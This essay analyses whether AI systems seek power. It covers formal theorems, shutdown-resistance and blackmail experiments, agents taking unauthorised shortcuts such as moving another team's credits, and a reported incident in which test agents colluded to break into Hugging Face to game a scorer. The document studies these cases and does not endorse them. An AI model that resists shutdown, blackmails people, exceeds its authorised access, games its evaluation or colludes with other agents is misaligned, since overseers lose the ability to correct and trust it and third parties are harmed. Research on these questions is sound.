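The two measures can differ because POWER is an average taken after the agent has arrived. The POWER of trade school includes the college careers that the student could still reach from there, although a student who wants one of them has no reason to go to trade school first. Because of this difference, Turner and colleagues needed the symmetry to prove that, in certain environments, the action that gains more POWER is also the one that most rearrangements favour.

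The forecasting agent from the start of this report might be in the student's position. Forty processors give it more options than four, and if it can release the spare ones, it loses nothing permanently. But if most of the jobs the company might set need only four, reserving the extra ones is a detour for most goals, and an optimal agent would usually skip it.

### Optimal policies and trained ones

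An optimal policy is a demanding ideal. Somebody filling in a lottery ticket could choose the winning numbers, in the sense that some policy picks them, but it would be odd to say that this person has the power to win. Turner and colleagues raise this problem in another appendix, along with a more abstract case.

An agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two outcomes, or right, where there are three. On the right, it has an astronomical number of actions to choose from. Almost all of them lead to the same outcome, and only one action leads to each of the other two. An optimal agent knows those two actions, so it has more options on the right, but a real agent would almost certainly never find them and would in practice have more options on the left.

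To handle this, the appendix defines a version of POWER based on the best policies the agent knows. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that starts by acting at random averages 1/2 at first. It averages 3/4 once it has learned to reach three of the five outcomes, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. It gains power by learning, without acquiring anything in its environment.

Many real agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which engineers let a system act, score the results with a reward function, and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. These agents are rarely optimal, and they often can't observe the whole state of their environment, although the model assumes they can. Turner and colleagues warn about both limitations and say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, but they expected the main conclusions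 to carry over.

Another difficulty is that the theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal, while engineers use it in training to adjust the agent. An agent that scores well in training may have learned to pursue something that was merely correlated with reward, or it may have learned habits that don't amount to a goal. Knowing the exact reward function therefore isn't enough to predict what the trained agent would do in a new situation.

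### Retargetable decision-makers

In a 2022 follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality. They considered any decision procedure with settings that someone could change, such as a utility function (a score for each outcome). A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead it to choose from the first set, some rearrangement of those settings leads it to choose from the second.

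They return to Pac-Man and simplify the game to three outcomes. The player can die at once, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the utilities are 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. A procedure that picks the highest utility chooses death. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes it choose survival. Each arrangement that leads to death gives two different ones that lead to survival, so at least twice as many arrangements lead to survival as to death. In general, if there are n distinct rearrangements of this kind, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set of outcomes.

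A procedure doesn't have to maximize anything to qualify. One that qualifies picks an outcome at random and survives two times in three, whatever its settings. Another reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. Turner and Tadepalli also show that a simple learner qualifies if it tries different actions and then repeats whichever seems to bring the most reward. A procedure that always heads for the ghost doesn't qualify, because changing its settings doesn't change what it does.

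The list of procedures makes the result broad, but it also shows that we can infer little about motives from the result. One procedure reads a number from 1 to 6. It has no goal, yet it "tends to seek power" because five of its six settings lead to survival.

The same theorem also predicts opposite behaviour depending on whether the agent's settings score actions or outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli use the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player starts with five possible actions, and suppose that every action except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If the settings score actions, most favour one of the four fatal ones, and the agent tends to die. If they score outcomes, such as which room the player ends up in, most favour staying alive.

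For trained agents, Turner and Tadepalli apply retargetability to the training process, which is retargetable if engineers can change the reward function and get agents that bring about different outcomes. They speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, which is plausible, since people want methods that can train agents for many different tasks. They note in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely, because training may not produce an agent that pursues reward.

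### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for the effect of training in the theorem. They count only the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set, rather than all possible goals.

One example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

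Suppose a trained agent reaches a state it never visited in training, and one of its options is to shut down. The training record contains nothing about the rewards of unvisited states, so any rearrangement of those rewards still gives a goal that fits the record.

In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward for some other states repeatedly by returning to them. A goal that makes shutdown the best choice must therefore give it a higher reward than any of these states, at least for a patient agent. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of these states makes staying on the best choice. With n such states there are n different swaps, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least n out of every n + 1 goals. If n is nine, that is at least 90 percent.

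Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions that they needed:

- The agent learns a goal during training, and that goal is a random pick from the training-compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and no state has a negative reward.
- The discount rate is high.
- From the new state, the agent can't reach any state that it visited in training.

The result depends on the ban on negative rewards. If staying on meant a long series of penalties, shutting down could be the best way to avoid them. The last assumption describes a very abrupt change. But if the company moved the forecasting agent to a new client, the agent would presumably still see spreadsheets much like the ones it trained on.

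The hardest assumption to accept is that training picks at random among the goals that fit the record. It might favour simpler goals, or goals that give weight to an instruction to stop even in unfamiliar surroundings. The share of agents that avoid shutdown could then be far from n/(n + 1), in either direction. Krakovna and Kramar do show that many goals are consistent with good behaviour in training and that, if those goals are counted equally, more of them lead an agent to avoid shutdown than to accept it.

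### Turner's change of mind

Turner at first drew a strong conclusion from his theorems. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he wrote that they suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction," because most of its possible goals conflict with human ones. He also predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

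A year later, he had changed his mind about how useful the early results were. On 16 May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the 2019 post in which he had presented them to other researchers. He still considered the post beautiful and "correct in its narrow technical claims," but now called it "practically irrelevant to alignment," the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He called his own earlier picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning "cripplingly unrealistic," and said the 2022 work on retargetability treated reward functions more realistically.

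Turner made a similar admission about optimal policies. Another researcher had told him in an online discussion that it was misguided to think about them at all, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex and has little bearing on systems that people could build. Turner had defended his approach as a useful simplification, like a physicist starting with a frictionless slope. He later added that he had been very wrong to disagree, and that failing to listen had made his work much less useful.

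Turner didn't find a mistake in the proofs, and he still thought the theorems were interesting. But he now thought they applied to agents that have some internal way of scoring outcomes and use it to plan, whatever reward function their designers trained them on. The count of rearrangements holds without any inner state, so it can't establish that an agent has a goal. On Turner's later view, someone who wants to apply the count to a trained agent first has to show that the agent has a goal and plans with it, a requirement that the original definitions avoided. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent meets it.

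## Power as something observed to grow

To establish that power has accumulated, as with the forecasting agent's forty processors, an observer only has to choose what to measure and measure it twice, whether or not the agent has a goal. But people and things can gain power without seeking it, and a candidate who loses every election has sought power without gaining any.

### Gaining and seeking

Suppose a retired bus driver finds a lottery ticket in a birthday card and wins ten million pounds. She can now do far more than before, but she did nothing to cause this. Even if she had bought the ticket herself, we wouldn't learn much about her from the win, since many people with the same hopes bought tickets and won nothing.

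A beech tree in a crowded wood also gains control, in its case over light. It grows towards a gap in the canopy and spreads its crown, leaving so little light underneath that the saplings there die. Unlike the bus driver, the tree does something that regularly leads to a gain in control.

A chain of bakeries can grow in much the same way. Suppose its founder retired after making a rule that the chain opens a new shop whenever an old one has paid off its loan. The bakers care about bread, the accountant applies the rule, and the manager signs the leases. Twenty years later the chain owns most of the bakeries in the county and can set the price it pays local mills for flour, even though nobody who works there wants to dominate the county.

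One way to distinguish gaining power from seeking it is to ask what would have happened if the power had been somewhere else. The bus driver would have opened the same card if it had held a book token, so the driver gained power without seeking it. The tree would have grown towards a gap elsewhere, and the chain would have opened a shop in the next town if one town had refused it a permit. So it makes sense to say that the tree and the chain seek something, although the tree has no desires and nobody at the chain desires power.

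It is harder to say what they seek. A seedling bends towards a lamp too dim to feed it, which suggests that it follows light and usually, but not always, gains by doing so. Likewise, the chain follows paid-off loans. Someone who has watched either of them gain ground for years could still be wrong about what it would do if following light or paid-off loans no longer helped it do so.

### Six ways to end up with forty processors

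The same problem arises with the forecasting agent. Its log for Tuesday shows forty processors and a job that needed four. Any of these could be the reason:

- The agent followed an instruction. An engineer once wrote a setup file that tells it to reserve forty processors for every job. If she changes the number to four, the agent should reserve four.
- The agent had an instrumental desire for the processors, because they would help with the forecast. If the company switches to forecasting software that can't use more than four, the agent should stop reserving the rest.
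- The agent had an intrinsic desire to control computing power. It should then keep reserving processors that are no use for any job, and put up with a worse forecast in order to hold on to them.
- The agent imitated a role. Its language model learned from a vast amount of text, some of it about cautious engineers who order too much of everything and some about fictional computers that take over the building. If the company describes the agent as a thrifty clerk, the number should fall even though the processors are as useful as before.
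- The agent exploited a scoring rule. Perhaps its developers scored it on speed during training and never charged it for idle machines. If they train it again with a charge, the habit should fade.
- It was an accident. Someone typed 40 for 4, or a faulty program sent the same request ten times. The number should then have no regular connection with what would help the agent, and the agent should make no effort to keep the extra machines.

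Reading Tuesday's log more closely won't help much with any of these. Somebody has to change something and look at the next log.

The test for an instrumental desire can mistake it for an intrinsic one. Like Hobbes's farmer, an agent can have a reason to hold more than it needs today. If it expects a bigger job on Friday, it may keep processors that are idle on Tuesday. To exclude this explanation, the company would also have to rule out later uses, and the agent would have to know that. An agent may also keep reserving machines that can't help it because it hasn't noticed the new software's limit.

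Some of the causes can also occur together. An agent that reserves processors because it expects a higher score for finishing early has an instrumental desire for them, as a means to that score. An agent that reserves them out of habit, because training rewarded doing so, may have no such desire. If both agents are told that speed no longer counts, the first should change its behavior, but the second might not.

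Researchers who investigate odd behaviour in language models rely heavily on tests of this sort. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that careful changes to a model's prompt or environment were by far the most effective way to check a suspected motive. In one case, the researchers traced a deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model staying consistent with earlier behaviour that they had made up for it. They also warn that it can be hard to tell what a change alters. For example, if the company tells the forecasting agent that spare processors are useless, the agent may also infer that somebody is monitoring costs.

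### Shutdown notices in the middle of a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that checks AI systems for dangerous behaviour, tested whether language models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. A model that stops people from switching it off has gained a little control, at least until the task ends.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how Palisade gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Three of the most capable models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

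Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because Palisade had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He is more struck by what happened when Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A much stronger instruction, that shutdown should take priority over literally any other instruction, reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2 percent.

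Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports, by contrast, that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent under an instruction with the same wording about priority. Palisade varied the position of its instructions as well as their wording, so the two accounts probably describe different versions of the prompt. If so, the position of an instruction can determine whether a model almost always resists or almost never does.

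Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, built a similar test to find out why this happens. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports how often the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, complied at once when the notice arrived. The team ran each version 1,000 times.

| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The shutdown notice comes in the middle of the task | 7% |
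| The user has warned the model to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The user has made clear that shutdown matters more than the task | 100% |
| As above, and the user says that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes after the task | 100% |

Google DeepMind's team used a stricter measure than Palisade, which counted only successful sabotage. A model failed the team's test if it so much as looked around its file system before shutting down, so Gemini, which passed 7 percent of runs in the first row, didn't necessarily sabotage the script in the other 93 percent. Often it tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. When it didn't comply despite the user's warning, it always mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress in its written reasoning. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500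 runs of each version.

Google DeepMind concluded that the models resisted because they had two conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which took priority. This is a good argument against a strong intrinsic desire to survive. A model with such a desire should have resisted most when it faced deletion, and kept resisting after it handed in its answers. The team grants that such a noisy experiment could have missed a mild preference for survival, and that resistance might return in a modified version.

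This is a weaker argument against an instrumental desire to stay on. Once the task was over, staying on had no further use and the resistance disappeared, as we would expect if the desire were instrumental. The ambiguity explains why the model still treated the maths as its job after the notice arrived, which gave it a reason to stay on.

Two commenters under the post disagreed about how much this matters. One thought that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence all along, but gave priority to explicit instructions once they had them. He argued that instructions can fix only one case at a time, and that the same logic will lead to other unwanted actions that nobody thought to forbid. The other commenter distinguished the narrow reasoning that being off would prevent a model from finishing its current task from a general tendency toward self-preservation that it might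 acquire in training. He thought that the narrow reasoning explained everything in the experiment. The first commenter replied that a model would only need to think harder to see that staying on helps with other tasks too. He may be right, but a model could see this without acting on it, and the experiment didn't test whether it would, because it gave the models only one task.

Neither of them dwelt on the possibility that Gemini may have treated the notice as part of the puzzle and worked around it, as someone might pick a lock in an escape room. The team used a language model to classify Gemini's reasoning. By that classification, Gemini considered whether the notice was part of the puzzle in 33 percent of the runs where it failed to comply in the original version, and in 89 percent of the smaller number of noncompliant runs where the user had warned it.

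### Blackmail in a fictional company

In the most widely discussed experiment of 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to a set of fictional emails. As Thorstad recounts it, the model could work out from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic then tested models from other companies in similar scenarios and named the behaviour "agentic misalignment". In a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints, Anthropic reported that models from every major provider it tested were willing to do at least some harmful things, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. It added that it knew of no such case outside experiments.

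*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* points out that models sometimes resorted to blackmail when the only pressure on them was the threat of replacement, with no conflict over their goals. They also continued when the prompt contained explicit safety warnings. This is harder to explain by ambiguous instructions than the results of the maths experiment, and it looks more like an intrinsic desire to survive. But a model that expects to do useful work in the future has an instrumental reason to avoid being replaced, whether or not the current prompt sets up a conflict.

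Anthropic defines agentic misalignment as models "independently and intentionally" choosing harmful actions, so the term includes a claim about motive. Its evidence for that claim is that the models reasoned strategically before acting. This rules out an accident, or nearly does, because a model that spells out the supervisor's weak position and then drafts the threat has not done so by mistake. It doesn't rule out that the models were imitating a role. The scenario has a secret affair, a five o'clock deadline and a machine with access to the mail, much like the plot of a thriller, and a model playing that machine would also reason strategically.

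Testers could try to separate the two explanations by keeping the threat but making the scenario less dramatic. Later work has partly done this. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts left out language stressing the model's goal. The team also said that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. The finding counts against a desire that models have in every setting, but it doesn't clearly favour role-play over an instrumental desire, since a model that cares less about its goal has less reason to stay switched on.

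*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions another common criticism of such experiments. Researchers find the behaviour by searching for it, so they learn little about how often it would occur in ordinary use. That criticism is fair, but the experiments still show that models from several companies would do these things in some circumstances, which nobody could have learned from their ordinary use.

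### Tests on newer models

In 2026, researchers tried to make their tests less like stories. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes the test closest to the forecasting agent. Ten models worked in simulated office systems on seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent must submit a job to a cluster of processors before a deadline. It can request more capacity or use a more privileged account that isn't its own. In another, an agent is short of money for cloud services and could take another team's credits without the finance department's approval.

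The researchers judged each run by the state the model left the system in, and corrected two cases manually. Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. Three tasks produced most of the shortcuts, including the raid on another team's budget but not the borrowed processor account.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also tested directly for an instrumental desire. The rules allowed the shortcut in two versions of each task, but it helped with the task in only one. Models used it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help. Their other figures imply that use fell from about 8 percent of runs to about half a percent. If the models had wanted other teams' credits or higher privileges for their own sake, they should have used the shortcut more often than this when it didn't help.

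When the researchers blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut could finish the job, use of the shortcut also rose, from 4 runs in 210 to 37. Telling models that success was critical made no difference. In most cases where a model took a shortcut, it had tried the official procedure first. GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after doing everything the rules permitted. It moved the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, blocked in the same way, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

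The researchers still decline to say what the models wanted, and they note that a shortcut's usefulness for one task doesn't show that models would seek the same thing for many different goals. A model imitating a role could also take shortcuts mainly when they help. Busy office workers, for example, borrow a colleague's login when it helps them finish a report, and seldom when it doesn't. A model that had learned this habit from text would behave much like one that had worked out the advantage for itself.

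Whether a record counts as power-seeking can depend on who reads it. In *SysAdmin* (2026), a July test of frontier models, another language model read the records and found power-seeking in 1.82 percent of cases. People checked 51 of its positive judgments, agreed with 40, and considered the other 11 benign. To make sure that their method would detect power-seeking, the researchers also told Gemini 2.5 Pro outright to seek power, which produced records of power-seeking caused by an instruction.

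Some of the new experiments make self-preservation harder to identify. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz told Fortune that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the two had a history of friendly dealings. The prompts had not stressed the importance of any goal. An observer would see a machine stay on against its operators' wishes, but the model that kept it on gained nothing obvious. That model might have been imitating loyalty or treating the other as useful, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

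*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for self-preservation more indirectly, by looking for inconsistencies. A model decides whether one piece of software should replace another, then decides again with the roles swapped. If it judges only on merit, its verdict shouldn't depend on which of the two roles it is given. A verdict that does depend on the role shows a bias in the model's own favour, which a count of refused shutdowns can't show. But the bias could come from a wish to survive or from a habit of defending whichever role the prompt assigns. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small model facing a shutdown must answer either KEEP or STOP. The paper calls KEEP a "self-preservation-like response" that likewise doesn't demonstrate a motive.

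### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The harm was real this time, and nobody had designed the situation to cause it.

At OpenAI's invitation, outside researchers spent six days at the company studying what the agents had done. METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

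The observed growth in the agents' power is hard to dispute. Within a few days they had gained one another's help, better access to the internet, and entry to another company's private data. What the agents wanted this power for matters a great deal to anyone trying to predict what such agents will do next, though it made little difference to Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test. They looked for a way to pass anyway and soon found one. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers and disqualify them for cheating. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, and they thought Hugging Face's systems might hold some clues. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not turned on any such check.

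The investigators had AI agents read the records of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason each one gave. Ninety-seven participants wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Many gave several reasons: 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Understanding the scorer was the main reason for around 60 participants. METR had no time to check these classifications closely and warns that they may contain errors.

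If they are roughly right, exploitation of a scoring rule explains more of the attack than any other cause on the list. OpenAI did not instruct the agents to attack Hugging Face, although a quarter of the hundred had an assignment from another agent, which is a kind of instruction. The attack was not an accident. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the user had authorised only the target of the test, and then carried on.

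One unplanned episode comes close to the test for an instrumental desire. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its own test, and sent other agents to find out. They found no connection, and the coordinating agent seems to have lost interest in the attack. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had no reason to stop. The evidence is thin, because this agent's record ends shortly afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

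Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to end their run or make them fail, so that the others could learn something about the scorer. This behaviour is hard to explain by a strong desire for their own survival, and easier to explain by a desire for the group to become more powerful. The records contain some signs of such a desire. Agents wrote of helping the "collective", and they shared tools they had no use for in their own tasks, reasoning that general capabilities might be useful to others. Of everything in the incident, this looks most like what people mean when they say that power is useful for almost any goal, but nearly all of these agents had the same goal, which was to pass the test.

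METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the separate question of how the agents came to behave like this. Training may have rewarded them for never giving up, or they may have been acting the way they had learned teams of hackers act. It would be useful to give the same model the same impossible tasks, tell it truthfully that nobody will check how it got its answers, and see whether it still looks for a way into other companies' systems. METR couldn't have run this experiment, because OpenAI did not give the investigators access to the model that had done most of the work, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

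## The argument that AI lacks human drives

The break-in at Hugging Face did not worry Yann LeCun. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed their sandboxes, the sealed-off computer environments that should have contained them. LeCun has argued for years that people who fear a machine takeover assume machines have a human drive to dominate, and Pinker and Zador have argued similarly. They are right that intelligence doesn't bring that drive with it. But their conclusions about what machines will do need a different argument.

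### Pinker, LeCun and Zador

In 2015 the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Pinker replied that stories about AI taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." History has its despots and serial killers, he wrote, because natural selection shaped certain testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He found it telling that so many of the people who make these predictions never imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. (A machine with no evolutionary history has no reason to take after either sex. Presumably he meant that plenty of clever people already lack the wish.)

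Four years later, Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* called the fear a confusion of beliefs with desires. He argued that human reasoning happens to come with goals such as beating rivals and gathering resources because natural selection is a competition. He attributed those goals to a circuit in the limbic brain, a group of regions involved in emotion, and saw no law requiring every intelligent system to have them.

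LeCun and Zador argued in Scientific American in September 2019 that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. People tend to confuse intelligence with dominance, they wrote, because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and leave offspring. Animals have survival instincts because those instincts helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. AI systems did not evolve this way, so people can set them whatever goals they like.

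LeCun and Zador drew their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females don't seek dominance, and the males fight over females only occasionally. LeCun and Zador concluded that seeking dominance is more closely correlated with testosterone than with intelligence.

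LeCun discussed orangutans again in a later social media post, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He said that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate, but orangutans don't because, though clever, they aren't social. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he expected AI to overtake humans in every domain but humans to stay in charge. He compared future AI to a staff member who is far cleverer than the boss but has no interest in taking over.

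### The argument in steps

None of the three sets the argument out formally, but it seems to go like this:

1. Those who seek power do so from a drive to dominate.
2. Natural selection produced that drive.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So AI systems lack the drive.
5. So AI systems will not seek power.

The fourth step assumes that only natural selection could produce the drive, but training on human writing might conceivably produce it too. Even if AI systems have no drive to dominate, the argument still fails at the last step, because "seek" can mean two things.

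If "seek power" means to go after power out of a desire for it, the first step is close to true by definition, and the fifth follows from the fourth. But the fifth step then means only that AI systems will not go after power out of a desire to dominate. That would still be true if the forecasting agent reserved every processor the company owns, locked out the engineers and refused to give anything back, as long as it did all this for the sake of the forecast.

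If "seek power" means to act in ways that regularly bring power, whatever the reason, the first step of the argument is false, though the conclusion would be very reassuring. Hobbes's farmer arms himself to keep his land, and the public health official takes over the port inspections to stop yellow fever. The bakery chain spreads across the county because its founder left a rule about loans.

So the argument seems to work only if a reader accepts the first step in one sense and the last step in the other. A less frightening example makes the mistake easier to see. Animals look for food because natural selection gave them hunger. A robot vacuum cleaner has never been hungry, but it would be wrong to conclude that it will not look for its charger.

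Both articles shift between what an AI would want and what it would do. Pinker asks whether an AI system would deliberately disable its safeguards, which is a question about behaviour, but he answers with a question about motive, "Why would it want to?", and then discusses alpha males. LeCun and Zador also ask why an AI would "want" to take over the world, and reply that it wouldn't. By the end of the article, they predict that robots will remain under human command even in the worst case.

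A defender could say that "want" here was meant to cover instrumental desires too. But then the evolutionary evidence is too weak. The newspaper editor wanted to approve budgets because that would help her get the paper out on time, not because natural selection gave her that wish. So the fact that an AI system never evolved isn't enough to show that it lacks such wishes. One would also have to look at its goals, what it can work out about achieving them, and what its designers have done to stop it.

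Pinker responded to the instrumental version separately, in a 2020 debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell published by the Future of Life Institute. He called it fallacious to argue that any intelligent system must protect itself because it can't achieve its goal if it doesn't exist, and he gave two counterexamples. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet. A bee dies when it stings, because its goal, so to speak, is the survival of the colony.

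These examples refute the claim that every complex system must work to preserve itself. Bostrom makes the weaker claim that survival would help with a wide range of goals. His thesis doesn't apply to the iPhone, which doesn't choose actions by their effect on a goal. The bee fits the thesis rather well, because something whose goal is best served by its own death has an instrumental reason to die. Pinker made a better point, at least about behaviour that customers would notice, when he remarked that nobody would buy a phone that whined and refused to work as its battery ran down.

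### What the argument does refute

The evolutionary argument is a good answer to the view that intelligence by itself brings a will to dominate. That view is common in films, and Pinker also finds it in a more respectable form. Some people note that humans wiped out the dodo and that European conquerors subjugated peoples with less advanced technology, and infer that a machine more intelligent than us would treat us the same way. This inference holds only if the machine has a reason to compete with us, because the conquerors and dodo hunters acted on motives that did not come from their intelligence.

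Nobody thinks that male elephants fight over rank because they are more intelligent than females. LeCun and Zador's comparison of a few species, made in a short opinion piece, can't establish what causes dominance-seeking in general. But they were attacking the claim that intelligence always brings the drive to dominate, and one intelligent animal without that drive is enough to refute it.

In the 2020 debate, Stuart Russell called the view a straw man and said he knew of no serious thinker on AI risk who held it. That is mostly fair. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis rules the view out, and Pinker himself called the thesis just a fancy name for Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence. But Russell had just asked his listeners whether they would rather be humans or chimpanzees, to show that general intelligence matters. Pinker objected that this sort of comparison again assumes that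 a smarter system will compete with us. He had a point, because anyone who uses the chimpanzees to argue that AI is dangerous, and not just more capable, still has to explain what the conflict would be about.

If the drive is missing, people also have less reason to expect a machine to want power for its own sake, which matters a good deal in deciding what to guard against.

### Staff who don't want the boss's job

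The evolutionary argument alone doesn't show that AI would be like LeCun's unambitious staff member. A machine that never evolved would lack the human drive to dominate, but it would also lack whatever makes human employees defer to a boss, such as habit, conscience and the fear of losing their salaries. LeCun seems to recognise this. In remarks that Futurism reported, he said that evolution had hardwired people for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants would have hardwired drives too. In the "apex species" post he wrote that "we will design AI" to be like the staff member. He also said that AI would not be built to fight humans for the same resources.

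The argument has changed here from saying that people are safe because nobody has given machines a certain drive to saying that they are safe because engineers will give machines a different one. The second claim may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering, and evidence about orangutans and testosterone is little help in judging whether the engineers will succeed. Lacking ambition is also not quite enough for safety, since the health official ends up with the laboratory, the port and the budget without wanting anyone's job.

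LeCun's more recent statements are mostly of this second kind. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicts that AI will work like a staff of diligent research assistants, and that "we will still be their boss" even if they are better at research. He compares this to the relationship between an adviser and a doctoral student, except that a student is supposed to become autonomous. In September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, that large language models are too limited to lead to humanlike intelligence. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) observes that he now disputes both the risk and the technology that is supposed to create it. Pinker's doubts in *Steven Pinker*, an interview with Marriott (2025), were also about ability. He said that language models tend to make things up, and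 was sceptical of the wilder predictions about office work.

None of these reasons equivocates on "seek," because none of them depends on what machines desire. LeCun's remark about Hugging Face even counts against the older argument. If agents can break into another company while doing just what people asked of them, then their lack of a drive to dominate did not protect Hugging Face. ("Exactly" is too strong, since OpenAI had not asked for that attack.)

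### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the long debate that began when LeCun shared the 2019 article on Facebook. One commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that he had never seen LeCun answer the argument from instrumental convergence. Olds said that an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market would resist being shut down, because it makes no money while it is off.

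Stuart Russell then described a toy Markov decision process in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, "however small," of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the optimal policy includes pressing the button, and he called this a simple mathematical observation.

In a milder version, the robot can disable its own off switch. Delivering the coffee is worth 1 and failing to deliver it is worth 0. Someone switches the robot off on the way with probability p. The designers may also have written a penalty of c for disabling the switch into the robot's objective.

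- If the robot leaves the switch alone, it delivers the coffee with probability 1 − p, so it can expect 1 − p.
- If it disables the switch, it is sure to deliver the coffee but pays the penalty, so it gets 1 − c.

It does better by disabling the switch exactly when c is below p.

Russell's robot faces no penalty for disabling its off switch, so c is 0. If p, the chance that it will be switched off, is 0.01, then leaving the switch alone is worth 0.99 and disabling it is worth 1, so the robot disables it. The same is true for any p above zero, which is why Russell could say "however small."

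LeCun replied that only a fool would build such a machine without safeguard terms in its objective. If the designers set c, the penalty for disabling the switch, at 0.05, then disabling it is worth 0.95. Leaving it alone is worth 0.99, so the robot does that. The robot's objective still includes only coffee and the penalty. It still has a small reason to avoid being switched off, but the penalty outweighs it.

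So Russell and LeCun can both be right. Russell's robot is a counterexample to the last step of the evolutionary argument, because it disables the switch without any drive to survive or dominate. LeCun's robot shows that a reason to do something can be outweighed by a reason not to. The remaining dispute is whether the designers of real systems will choose the right actions to penalise and make the penalties large enough.

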